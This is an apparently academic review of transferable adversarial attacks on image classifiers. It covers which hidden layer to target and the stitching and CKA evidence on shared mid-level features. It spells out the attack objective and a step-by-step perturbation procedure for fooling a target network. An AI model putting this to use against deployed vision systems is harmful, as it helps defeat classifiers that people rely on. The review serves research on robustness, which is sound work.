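# Shared mid-level features and the choice of layer in transferable adversarial attacks

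## Feature-level attacks and the choice of a layer

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained neural network gives the wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a grid of pixel values, return a score for each category, and predict the category with the highest score. These networks are differentiable, so anyone with a copy of one can calculate which small change to each pixel would push the scores towards a mistake.

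Attackers often have no access to the weights or gradients of the network they want to fool, called the target model. They usually get around this by computing the alteration on a surrogate model, a different network that they have in full (papers also call it the source or white-box model), and then feeding the altered image to the target. If an image altered to fool the surrogate also fools the target, the alteration transfers.

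Adversarial images transfer unevenly between models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and benchmarked them under one protocol. The simplest iterative attack altered each image in ten small steps, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time, so most of the weaknesses the attack exploited were specific to ResNet-50.

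A feature-level attack is one way to look for perturbations that are less specific to the surrogate. The attacker changes an image x to alter f_l(x), the output of a hidden layer l in the surrogate, rather than targeting the final scores. The attacker must therefore choose a layer, and authors usually choose one near the middle on the grounds that different networks share mid-level features.

All of these attacks have a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how much they can change any pixel. The 2026 benchmark uses the customary 16/255, or 16 steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 4/255, in its main tests. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues)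 goes up to 0.07, about 18/255. Both papers mainly use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, whereas the benchmark uses larger photographs from the thousand-class ImageNet family.

### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen beforehand, which is far harder. In the 2026 benchmark, the untargeted version of BFA, a feature-level method, fooled VGG-16 on 94.1% of images. The targeted version succeeded on only 4.2% of images against VGG-16 and 24.8% against the surrogate itself.

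Researchers also use different denominators. In the benchmark, Wang and colleagues divide the number of altered images that the target misclassifies by the number of all altered images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as Q/P, where P is the number of images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. Inkawhich and colleagues report both kinds of rate for both kinds of attack, which makes four measures.

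The two denominators can give very different success rates. In one ImageNet test by Inkawhich and colleagues, a targeted attack scored 2.57% over all images and 8.63% over the images that had already reached the chosen label on the surrogate. These rates imply that the attack reached its chosen label on the surrogate for at most three images in ten. The choice of denominator matters in a layer sweep, in which a researcher repeats the same attack with each layer in turn as its objective and plots success on the target against depth (the transfer curve). If the attack is weak even on the surrogate at some layer, the conditional rate there is based on only a few, probably unusual, images, and the curve can look good at a depth that is a poor choice for the attack.

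Huang and colleagues plot the accuracy that the target keeps after the attack, so a lower curve means better transfer. Their figure also includes images that the target would have misclassified without the attack (about 5% for their CIFAR-10 networks), while Inkawhich and colleagues keep only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack.

Absolute fooling rates are not comparable across papers, even when the settings look the same. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard momentum attack from ResNet-50, with ten steps at 16/255, fooled a vision transformer 31.7% of the time. The 2026 benchmark reports 14.5% for nominally the same attack on the same kind of network. The step sizes differ slightly, and different pretrained weights could explain much of the remaining gap, since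 the benchmark warns that recent ResNet weights are more robust than older ones. Comparisons between layers within one paper are much safer.

### What a layer is in three families of network

A convolutional layer slides small filters, typically three pixels by three, across its input and records how well each filter matches the patch at each position. A layer with 256 filters outputs 256 maps, which then pass through a simple nonlinear function. In a plain convolutional network such as VGG-19, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Deeper layers generally have more maps, pooling steps halve the maps' height and width at several points, and each number in a deep map depends on a larger area of the image. An attacker can stop after any convolution and use its output as f_l(x).

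A residual network such as ResNet-50 groups its convolutions into blocks, and each block adds its result to its input, turning z into z + F(z). The blocks form four stages, and the feature maps shrink from one stage to the next. In a densely connected network such as DenseNet-121, every layer inside a dense block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, and short transition layers compress the accumulated feature maps between blocks. A single convolution is an awkward place to split either network, because information also bypasses it. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) describes feature-level attacks in the usual way, by splitting the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). In a residual network, this split is clean only at the edge of a block, where a single array holds everything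 the later layers receive. "Layer" in these papers therefore tends to mean a block or a whole stage.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. The common ViT-B/16 splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and converts each one into a vector of 768 numbers called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, from which it later computes the label. The tokens then pass through twelve blocks with the same structure. In each block, an attention step updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. A layer here is the whole token sequence after a given block. The sequence has the same shape after every block, so a plain vision transformer has no stages. Even its first block can mix information from opposite corners of the image. Some transformers used as targets in the benchmark,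 including Swin and PiT, shrink their grid in stages as a convolutional network does, so what counts as a layer differs among transformers.

### The objective and one step of the attack

The generic untargeted objective is to move the hidden representation as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \| f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \|_2^2$$

Here δ is the perturbation, one number per pixel and colour channel, and the condition under the maximum says that no entry may exceed ε. The targeted version moves the representation towards that of another image, x_t, which belongs to the class the attacker wants:

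$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \| f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x_t) \|_2$$

Inkawhich and colleagues used this loss in their Activation Attack. They kept a library of images for each class (100 for CIFAR-10, 20 for ImageNet) and chose as x_t the image whose representation at layer l was farthest from that of x.

Neither formula contains a class score, so the attacker relies on the later layers to turn a shifted representation into a wrong label. This is not guaranteed, and Inkawhich and colleagues list it among their assumptions.

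One step of the untargeted attack runs as follows.

1. Run x + δ through the surrogate as far as layer l, and subtract the stored f_l(x). Call the difference d.
2. Send d backwards from layer l to the pixels. By the chain rule the gradient of the objective is 2Jᵀd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's output with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add it to a running total, the momentum, which smooths out changes of direction between steps.
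4. Keep only the sign of each entry in that total, and move every pixel by a fixed amount α in that direction. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps, α is 1.6/255.
5. Clip δ back inside ±ε, and clip the image to valid pixel values.

For the targeted attack d is the difference from f_l(x_t), and the pixels move against the gradient.

The choice of l affects the first two steps. It determines which numbers the attacker compares and where the backward pass begins, so layers after l do not influence δ. If l is near the input, the attacker disturbs the output of a few filters, and later layers may cancel the disturbance. If l is the last layer, f_l(x) is the list of class scores, and the feature-level attack becomes an attack on those scores. Inkawhich and colleagues include the last layer in their sweeps.

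In the untargeted formula, the difference d is zero at δ = 0 and so is the gradient, so the attack needs a little random noise to start. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from an existing adversarial image x′, which any ordinary attack can supply. They look for a new image x″ that maximises the dot product of f_l(x″) − f_l(x) with f_l(x′) − f_l(x), which means a larger disturbance at layer l in roughly the direction that already worked. They do this inside the network because, they argue, ε caps the change in pixels but not the change at layer l, which may still have a lot of room to grow. In this version the layer is the only new setting the attacker has to choose.

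Later methods weight the entries of f_l(x) by their estimated importance, and a few sum the disturbance over all layers, so no single layer has to be chosen. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists many methods of both kinds.

### Three claims behind the middle layer

The explanation that "mid-level features are shared" runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

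(a) **Middle layers of different networks hold the same features.** Inkawhich and colleagues assume this explicitly. They argue that networks trained on similar data should learn similar hierarchies of features, and they cite an experiment by Jason Yosinski and colleagues that transplanted layers from one network into another. Researchers disagree about where in the network the shared features sit, though they use them to justify much the same practice. Inkawhich and colleagues place them in "deep and highly abstract layers". *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* is motivated by shared "low-level representations". According to the 2026 benchmark, intermediate features carry more semantic information common to different architectures.

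(b) **Attacks on middle layers transfer because of this sharing.** This could be false even if claim (a) is true. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that earlier experiments found that larger disturbances in the middle feature maps generally go with more transfer, but that finding doesn't involve any measure of sharing. Perhaps middle layers are just easy to disrupt. Wang, Yao and colleagues added random noise to the features of convolutional networks and found that it affected performance much more in intermediate layers than in the shallowest or deepest ones, which would fit that explanation. If sharing explains the transfer, then transfer should rise and fall with the similarity between surrogate and target, across both layers and pairs of networks. Targeted attacks also need more than shared features. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that the direction from one class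 to another is about the same in both networks, and two networks could share features without meeting that assumption.

(c) **The best relative depth is the same for every architecture.** Relative depth is a layer's position as a fraction of the way from input to output. People rarely state this claim outright, but recommending "a middle layer" for a new surrogate relies on something like it. Inkawhich and colleagues did not expect it to hold. They left the best layer "to experimentation" because architectures differ in length and design. The 2026 benchmark cannot test the claim because its untargeted feature-level attacks all start from ResNet-50.

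Layers described as "intermediate" can sit at very different depths. Huang and colleagues number seven possible layers in ResNet-18 from 0 to 6 and prefer l = 4, the output of the third of four stages. Counting only layers with trainable weights, that is layer 13 of 18, or 72% of the way through. Their choice for DenseNet-121, l = 6, is the transition after the third of four dense blocks, at layer 88 of 121, or 73%. But for Inception-v3, a convolutional network usually counted as 48 layers deep, the same paper attacks a layer named Conv2d_4a_3x3, which is only the fifth convolution. Layer numbers also mean little outside the paper that uses them. Inkawhich and colleagues found that their best CIFAR-10 layer in DenseNet-121 was number 21, while Huang and colleagues chose number 6 in the same architecture, but the two groups were counting from different lists.

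## Experiments that transplant layers between networks

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment that Inkawhich and colleagues cite to support claim (a). "Transferable" in the title refers to reusing part of a trained network for a different task, not to adversarial images.

### Copying layers into a new network

Yosinski and colleagues looked for the depth at which a network's features change from general to specific. They call features learned on task A general to the extent that they also work for another task B. To get two comparable tasks, they randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained a separate network on each set. Both networks had the layers of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed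 by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

They then built new networks for task B, for every n from 1 to 7:

1. Copy the first n layers from one of the two trained networks.
2. Fill the remaining layers with random weights.
3. Train the new network on B's pictures, either with the copied layers frozen, so that their weights cannot change, or with all layers free to learn (fine-tuning).

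Copying layers from network A tests how well A's features work for B's task. Copying them from network B instead gives a control, since the task stays the same.

The control matters because freezing layers can reduce accuracy by itself. Neighbouring layers train together and can come to depend on each other in ways that new upper layers fail to relearn, which Yosinski and colleagues call fragile co-adaptation. Any loss in the control must come from broken co-adaptation, and the extra loss with layers from A comes from features too specialised for A.

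An ordinary network trained on half of the classes classified 62.5% of its validation images correctly. Yosinski and colleagues plot most of the other accuracies, so the table describes the frozen-layer results mostly in words.

| Layers copied (n) | Loss with layers from B (control) | Loss with layers from A | Main cause of the loss from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | almost none | |
| 3 | some | slight | co-adaptation |
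| 4, 5 | the largest in the control | significant | co-adaptation |
| 6 | small | significant | specialised features |
| 7 | almost none | about 8 points | specialised features |

Fine-tuning removed the drop in accuracy in the control, and networks that started with A's layers then beat the ordinary network by 1.6 points on average. But an attacker cannot retrain the target, so the results with frozen layers are the relevant ones.

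The random split leaves the two tasks very alike, with six or seven kinds of cat in each half. A harder test used 551 classes of man-made things for one task and 449 natural classes for the other. The accuracy lost by freezing copied layers grew faster with depth than with the random split, reaching about 25 points by the last copied layer. Random, untrained layers did even worse, with accuracy falling quickly over the first two layers and staying near chance from the third onwards.

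These results give some support to the idea that mid-level features are general. On the random split, specialisation explains less than half of the loss in accuracy up to conv5, the fifth of the network's eight layers. But the first two layers were the most general, so an attacker who chose a layer by its generality would choose one of those.

A bigger problem is that the experiment measures generality across tasks, while the attack depends on features shared across networks. Training new upper layers for task B on top of A's features shows whether those features contain enough information for B, but not whether a network trained on B alone would have learned the same ones. This matters because the target model is already trained and doesn't use surrogate features it never learned. The experiment also used a single architecture, so it can't show whether a ResNet and a vision transformer share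 any mid-level features. *Neural Dataset Generality* (2016) argues that even the two tasks came from one dataset of natural images, which forced the networks to learn very general filters.

### Matching units one by one

A direct test of feature sharing has to compare networks that were trained separately. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on all of ImageNet, using nearly the AlexNet architecture and different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy.

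For each unit in the first network (in a convolutional layer, a unit is one feature map), Li and colleagues recorded its activations over the ImageNet validation images and found the unit in the same layer of the second network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some units had almost perfect counterparts. In conv1, 17% had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, rising to 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3 and 92% in conv4, before falling to 75% in conv5. Although the networks had the same architecture, training images and accuracy, their individual units matched least well around the middle. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave much the same matches.

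A unit with no one-to-one counterpart could still be a mixture of several units in the other network. Li and colleagues checked this by training a linear map to predict each unit from the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. From conv3 upwards the predictions were poor at every penalty setting. The error for conv4 stayed between 0.42 and 0.49, while in conv1 it ranged from 0.52 under the heaviest penalty down to 0.16. Li and colleagues could not say whether the upper layers' features were unique to each network or the map had trained badly.

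### Model stitching

An attack doesn't need units to match one to one, because each layer reads weighted mixtures of the units below it. Model stitching is a more forgiving test. It joins the first layers of network B to the last layers of network A through a small connector, and asks how much accuracy this costs. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty at layer ℓ as

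$$\min_{s \in S} \; \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $B_{\le \ell}$ is network B up to layer ℓ, $A_{>\ell}$ is the part of A above that layer, s is the connector, S is the set of permitted connectors and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on test images. Both networks stay frozen and only s learns. Researchers keep s simple so that it can translate between two sets of features without computing new ones. For convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the maps at each position with weighted sums of those maps and cannot look at neighbouring positions.

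Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They kept the upper layers of AlexNet and replaced the lower ones with layers from three other networks of "similar, but not identical" structure, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a dataset of scenes) and one on a mixture of the two. Without a connector, the joined networks had error rates above 99%, compared with 43% for AlexNet itself. The table lists the error rates with a connector next to Li and colleagues' results for unmatched units, since both groups worked with the five convolutional layers of AlexNet-like networks.

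| Layer | Relative depth | Units with no match above 0.5 | Error, lower layers trained on ImageNet | Error, trained on the mixture | Error, trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 13% | 17% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 25% | 37% | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 38% | 63% | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 50% | 92% | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 63% | 75% | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The ImageNet column is closest to an attacker's usual situation, where surrogate and target were trained on the same images. Replacing everything up to conv4 lowered accuracy by three points there, even though Li and colleagues found good counterparts for only 8% of units at conv4. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that separately trained networks hold much the same information in their middle layers and divide it among their units differently. In the Places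 column, accuracy fell by 11 points at conv4 and 22 at conv5, which shows how much the training task matters in deeper layers.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test on newer architectures. On CIFAR-10 images, they trained ResNet-18 at three widths, the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, each twice from different random weights. Joining the two copies of a network at any layer added at most about 3 points of error. On ImageNet, they joined ResNet-50s trained without labels to a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and the added error stayed within about 5 points at every layer. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also matched convolutional networks of the same architecture, using a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) as the connector.

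Bansal and colleagues also tested when layers stop being interchangeable. When they trained a network on coarse labels, such as animals versus objects, or randomised up to half the labels, the first half of its layers could still replace those of a standard network, but the later layers could not. When they trained a network on fewer images, its first few layers transplanted well, but accuracy fell quickly once middle layers were included. The middle layers therefore depended most on the amount of training data, which fits poorly with the idea that all networks converge on the same mid-level features.

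The effect of stitching also depends on which network supplies the layers. Layers from a wide ResNet-18 improved a narrow one, but the narrow network's layers did not help the wide one. A surrogate might therefore have all the features the target uses plus others the target lacks, and the attacker can't determine from the feature-level objective which of these the perturbation disrupts.

### Stitching across architectures

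Lenc and Vedaldi paired networks with slightly different architectures. Bansal and colleagues paired networks whose architectures differ only in width, and they stitched their vision transformer only to another vision transformer. They warn that joining two different architectures "can be tricky" and depends on a careful choice of connector.

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes from different architectures. Surprisingly, they found that a connector could reach high accuracy even when it joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. If that result holds, a good score for two middle layers is weak evidence that they correspond to each other.

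*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models are "reliably stitchable" if the connector is trained appropriately, even when they differ in pretraining data and objective, and when one learned from text as well as images. Instead of training a connector, *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) re-expresses each model's features in a common relative form, so that a decoder trained on one model's features can work on another's. The accuracies are good, but they are averages over all pairs of models and could hide a pair that does badly.

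For attacks, the most important pairing is a convolutional network with a vision transformer, because adversarial images transfer worst between them. Neither Lenc and Vedaldi nor Bansal and colleagues tried it. *NinaXander* (2026), a study that connects recurrent language models to transformers, says stitching across architectures remained an open problem after Bansal and colleagues. That is too strong for convolutional networks, given Hernandez and colleagues' work, but it seems fair for more distant families. For images, there is no obvious technical barrier. The 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16 form a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as ResNet-50's maps after its third stage, so a connector could work position by position. It would also need a way to produce the class token, which has no equivalent in ResNet-50.

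### How a connector can succeed without shared features

Because the connector is trained, a successful stitch can be weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. Bansal and colleagues tested this by stitching the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 to the later layers of a trained one. The penalty was high at deep layers but low at early ones, so a successful stitch near the input proves very little, since random filters would do almost as well there.

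In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues retrained every layer above the frozen ones, which leaves far more room for learning. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on ResNet-164, it could fail to distinguish trained lower layers from untrained ones. This problem doesn't apply to Yosinski's experiment, where networks with three or more untrained lower layers had near-chance accuracy.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) compared two networks that they knew relied on different features. They trained one ResNet-18 to name handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to name the background colour while the digits varied at random. They then trained connectors on images in which each digit always had its own background colour. At every layer they tried, the digit network scored higher with the colour network's lower layers than with its own.

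Smith and colleagues next removed the digits altogether, feeding plain coloured images through a colour network and into the upper layers of a network trained only on grey digits. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99.0% for the intact digit network on its own task. They then replaced the lower network with ten clusters of random vectors, which also worked. This is probably because the upper layers only need ten distinguishable inputs, and the connector learns to turn each colour or noise cluster into activations that the upper layers classify as a particular digit.

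Smith and colleagues point out that these later tests depart from the usual procedure, because the connector learns a different task from the one the receiving network learned. They report similar successes with networks trained on ImageNet, including a stitch between an ImageNet network and one trained to recognise bird songs. All these cases seem to need lower layers whose output already separates the classes. Solid colours are separable from the first layer on, but classes of photographs usually become separable only late in a network, so this criticism probably applies most strongly to stitches at deep layers. Untrained filters weaken the evidence from stitches at early layers, so a successful stitch between image classifiers is most informative in the middle layers.

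The stitch measures information about labels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that training a connector on the usual classification loss amounts to minimising the usable information about the label that the original layers have and the replacement layers lack. A perfect score therefore means that the replacement layers are as good a basis for predicting the label, but they could use different features. For example, if colour and shape always indicate the same label, one network could rely on colour and the other on shape.

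Connectors trained on classification loss can also give misleading measurements of similarity. In the experiments of *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), they produced activations far outside the range that the upper layers normally receive, sometimes even between layers of identical architecture. By this measure, some layers were more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Fitting the connector directly to the original activations avoided the problem when a match was possible. It is unclear how far these failures extend to other tasks and models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also warns that the connector's design and position affect the measured similarity, and that randomness in its training makes results less stable. However, Bansal and colleagues found that the connector's filter size, from 1×1 to 9×9, hardly mattered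 for a pair of ResNet-18s.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes Smith and colleagues' result to invariances, the changes to an image that a network does not respond to. The colour network is invariant to shape and the digit network to colour, and ordinary stitching accounts for neither. This matters for transfer attacks because a perturbation transfers only if the target network also responds to it. A connector trained and run on unaltered images gives no direct evidence of whether it does.

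### The evidence for claim (a)

If "the same features" means the same individual detectors, Li and colleagues' results count against claim (a), since their networks matched worst in the middle layers. A weaker version remains plausible, in which networks of the same or similar architecture, trained on the same images, have middle layers that are interchangeable up to a simple linear map, with a loss of a few points of accuracy. Stitching supports that version fairly well within convolutional networks and, on the evidence of one pair of twins, within vision transformers. It provides much less evidence about pairs from different families.

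None of these experiments shows that the middle layers of a network are the most shared. In AlexNet, generality and stitching accuracy were highest near the input and mostly fell with depth. The stitching penalty between Bansal and colleagues' twin networks was close to zero at every depth. If attacks on middle layers do transfer best, sharing can't be the whole explanation, because the first two layers are shared at least as much.

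Also, even if a linear map connects two layers, a perturbation that works on one may not work on the other. Suppose the target's representation is roughly M f_l(x), where M is the map a connector has learned. An attack that shifts the surrogate's representation by d would then shift the target's by about Md, which might be large or close to zero, depending on whether M preserves the direction of d. This approximation may also fail under attack, because M only has to be accurate for ordinary images, and the attacker moves f_l(x) as far from its ordinary value as the pixel budget allows.

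## Measuring how similar two networks' hidden layers are

Stitching needs a trained connector, which can itself contribute to the stitched network's performance. Researchers avoid this problem by running the same images through two networks and comparing the activations directly. The usual score for this comparison is linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) recommended over several older measures. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also relies on CKA to compare convolutional networks because of its "robustness in capturing representational similarity", though several critics dispute this robustness.

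### Linear CKA and a small example

Suppose n images go through both networks. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per unit in the chosen layer of the first network, and let Y be the same kind of table for the second. The two layers can have different numbers of units. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

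where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

The numerator also equals the dot product of two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the similarity between each network's activations for every pair of images. A high score therefore means that the same pairs of images have similar activations in both networks, even if the networks use different units. Rotating or reflecting the activations, reordering the units, or multiplying all the activations by one constant leaves the score unchanged.

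In this example, a layer with two units has activations X of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four images. The table compares X with the activations of three other layers.

| Other layer | Its activations for the four images | CKA with X |
|---|---|---|
| X rotated by 45° | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) | 1 |
| One unit | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| One unit | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 |

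For the middle row, YᵀX is (2, 0), so the numerator is 4. The denominator is √8 × 2, or about 5.66, which gives a score of 0.71. The 0 in the last row shows only that the two layers have no linear relationship on these images. X still determines Y exactly, because Y's single unit equals |a| − |b|, where a and b are the two units of X.

If X's first unit is multiplied by 10, the rows of X become (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Comparing this layer with a network that has only the original first unit gives a numerator of 400, a denominator of 200.01 × 2 and a score of 0.99995. The score is almost perfect even though the smaller network cannot distinguish the third image from the fourth.

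Kornblith and colleagues explain this behaviour by rewriting CKA in terms of principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary, ordered from the most variance to the least:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Here λ is proportional to the variance along a component, and u gives each image's position along it. Each pair of components is weighted by the product of their variances. In the stretched layer, the second component has a hundredth of the variance of the first, so losing it hardly changes the score.

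λ measures variance across ordinary images, but an attacker can push a representation in directions where ordinary images barely differ. The untargeted objective adds up squared changes over all units, so a change of 5 in the second unit increases it as much as a change of 5 in the first, even though the second unit's values normally go no higher than 1. A target with only the first unit wouldn't respond to that change, despite a CKA of 0.99995. Like stitching, CKA can't show how often real attacks move in such directions, because researchers normally compute it on unaltered images.

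Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks mostly share their high-variance directions. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights by checking, for each principal component of the first, whether the second network's image-similarity matrix acted on it in the same way. The networks agreed on the largest components but shared far fewer directions than they had units. In the penultimate layer, which has 64 units, they shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Most of the directions available to an attacker at that layer are probably specific to the surrogate.

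### Matching layers across convolutional networks

To choose between measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a plain ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position. Guessing would be right about one time in ten.

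| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| CKA's numerator without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), two summary scores | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| SVCCA (CCA after dropping the smallest components), two summary scores | 9.9% and 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |

CCA finds weighted combinations of units in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA, but weighted by variance. Because CCA lacks this weighting, its score doesn't change when either layer's activations go through an invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with this property gives the same result for all full-rank layers with at least as many units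 as images. Convolutional layers often have that many units.

CKA lacks this tolerance, which is one reason it can disagree with stitching. In the four-image example, the original X and the stretched X have a CKA of only 0.71, but a linear connector could turn the stretched X back into the original by dividing its first unit by 10.

CKA's lead over the older measures was specific to this kind of network. On translation transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also depends only on the ranking of layers. A match rate of 99.3% shows that layer 5 resembles the other network's layer 5 more than its layer 4 or 6, but not how close the resemblance is.

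Kornblith and colleagues also found that separately trained copies of a network became more alike as the networks got wider, and that early layers reached their maximum similarity at smaller widths than later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, were alike in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones. These results fit Yosinski and colleagues' finding that features are most general near the input, and they show no peak in the middle layers.

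The comparisons between architectures are relevant to claim (c), that the best relative depth is the same everywhere. Kornblith and colleagues compared convolutional networks of different depths, with and without residual connections, and found that a deeper network's extra layers seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower one. If so, layers at the same relative depth should roughly correspond, at least within this family.

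The correspondence did not hold in very deep plain networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated each layer of a plain network eight times, accuracy fell, and more than half of the layers became almost the same as the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving before the halfway point. The middle layer of that network therefore functions like a late layer in a shallower one, and an attacker who picked it by relative depth would attack something close to the final representation.

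Residual networks didn't have this problem. In ResNet-62, block outputs resembled each other but not the activations inside blocks, which supports the usual practice of attacking residual networks at block boundaries. Layers with the same feature map size were also more alike than layers from different stages.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare two ResNets with four vision transformers (ViTs) of different sizes, a pairing of architectures that the classic stitching experiments left out. Unless they specified otherwise, they trained all the models on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. For each pair of layers, they averaged the score over 20 samples of 10,240 images. Their layer counts are much higher than the number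 of blocks because they included normalisation layers and activations inside blocks.

The two families lined up at different relative depths.

| Part of the ResNet | Most similar part of the ViT |
|---|---|
| Lower half | Roughly the lowest quarter |
| Upper half | Roughly the next third |
| No close match | The final third |

With the largest models, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 corresponded to about the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14.

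This counts against choosing layers by the same relative depth in both architectures. If the correspondence is fairly even within each row, a ResNet layer three-quarters of the way up matches a ViT layer about 40% of the way up, around the fifth of twelve blocks. An attacker who moved from a ResNet surrogate to a ViT and kept the same relative depth would be attacking a part of the ViT that resembles no ResNet layer. However, this only shows which layers are similar, and the best layer to attack might not follow the same pattern.

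Raghu and colleagues trace the early mismatch to attention. A ViT's first block contains several attention heads. Some mix only nearby patches, as a convolution does, while others reach across the whole image. They split the heads by how far they reach and compared each group with the early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the reach increased. They suggest that the final third of the ViT's layers differ because they mainly process the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

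Early and late layers were also much more alike in the ViTs than in the ResNets, where the layers formed distinct stages and early ones had little in common with late ones. Raghu and colleagues attribute this largely to the skip connections, which add each step's input to its output. Relative to the update that a block computes, the signal passing through the skip connection was much larger in ViTs than in ResNet-50. In the first half of the ViTs, the skip connections mostly carried the class token forward while the blocks rewrote the patch tokens, and in the second half this reversed. In ViTs trained without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. Accuracy dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle.

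If neighbouring layers in a ViT are this similar, a CKA score is little help in telling a good layer from a mediocre one. The similarity might also be partly an artifact of CKA. Skip connections could carry a few high-variance directions through the whole network and keep CKA high, while the low-variance directions change from block to block.

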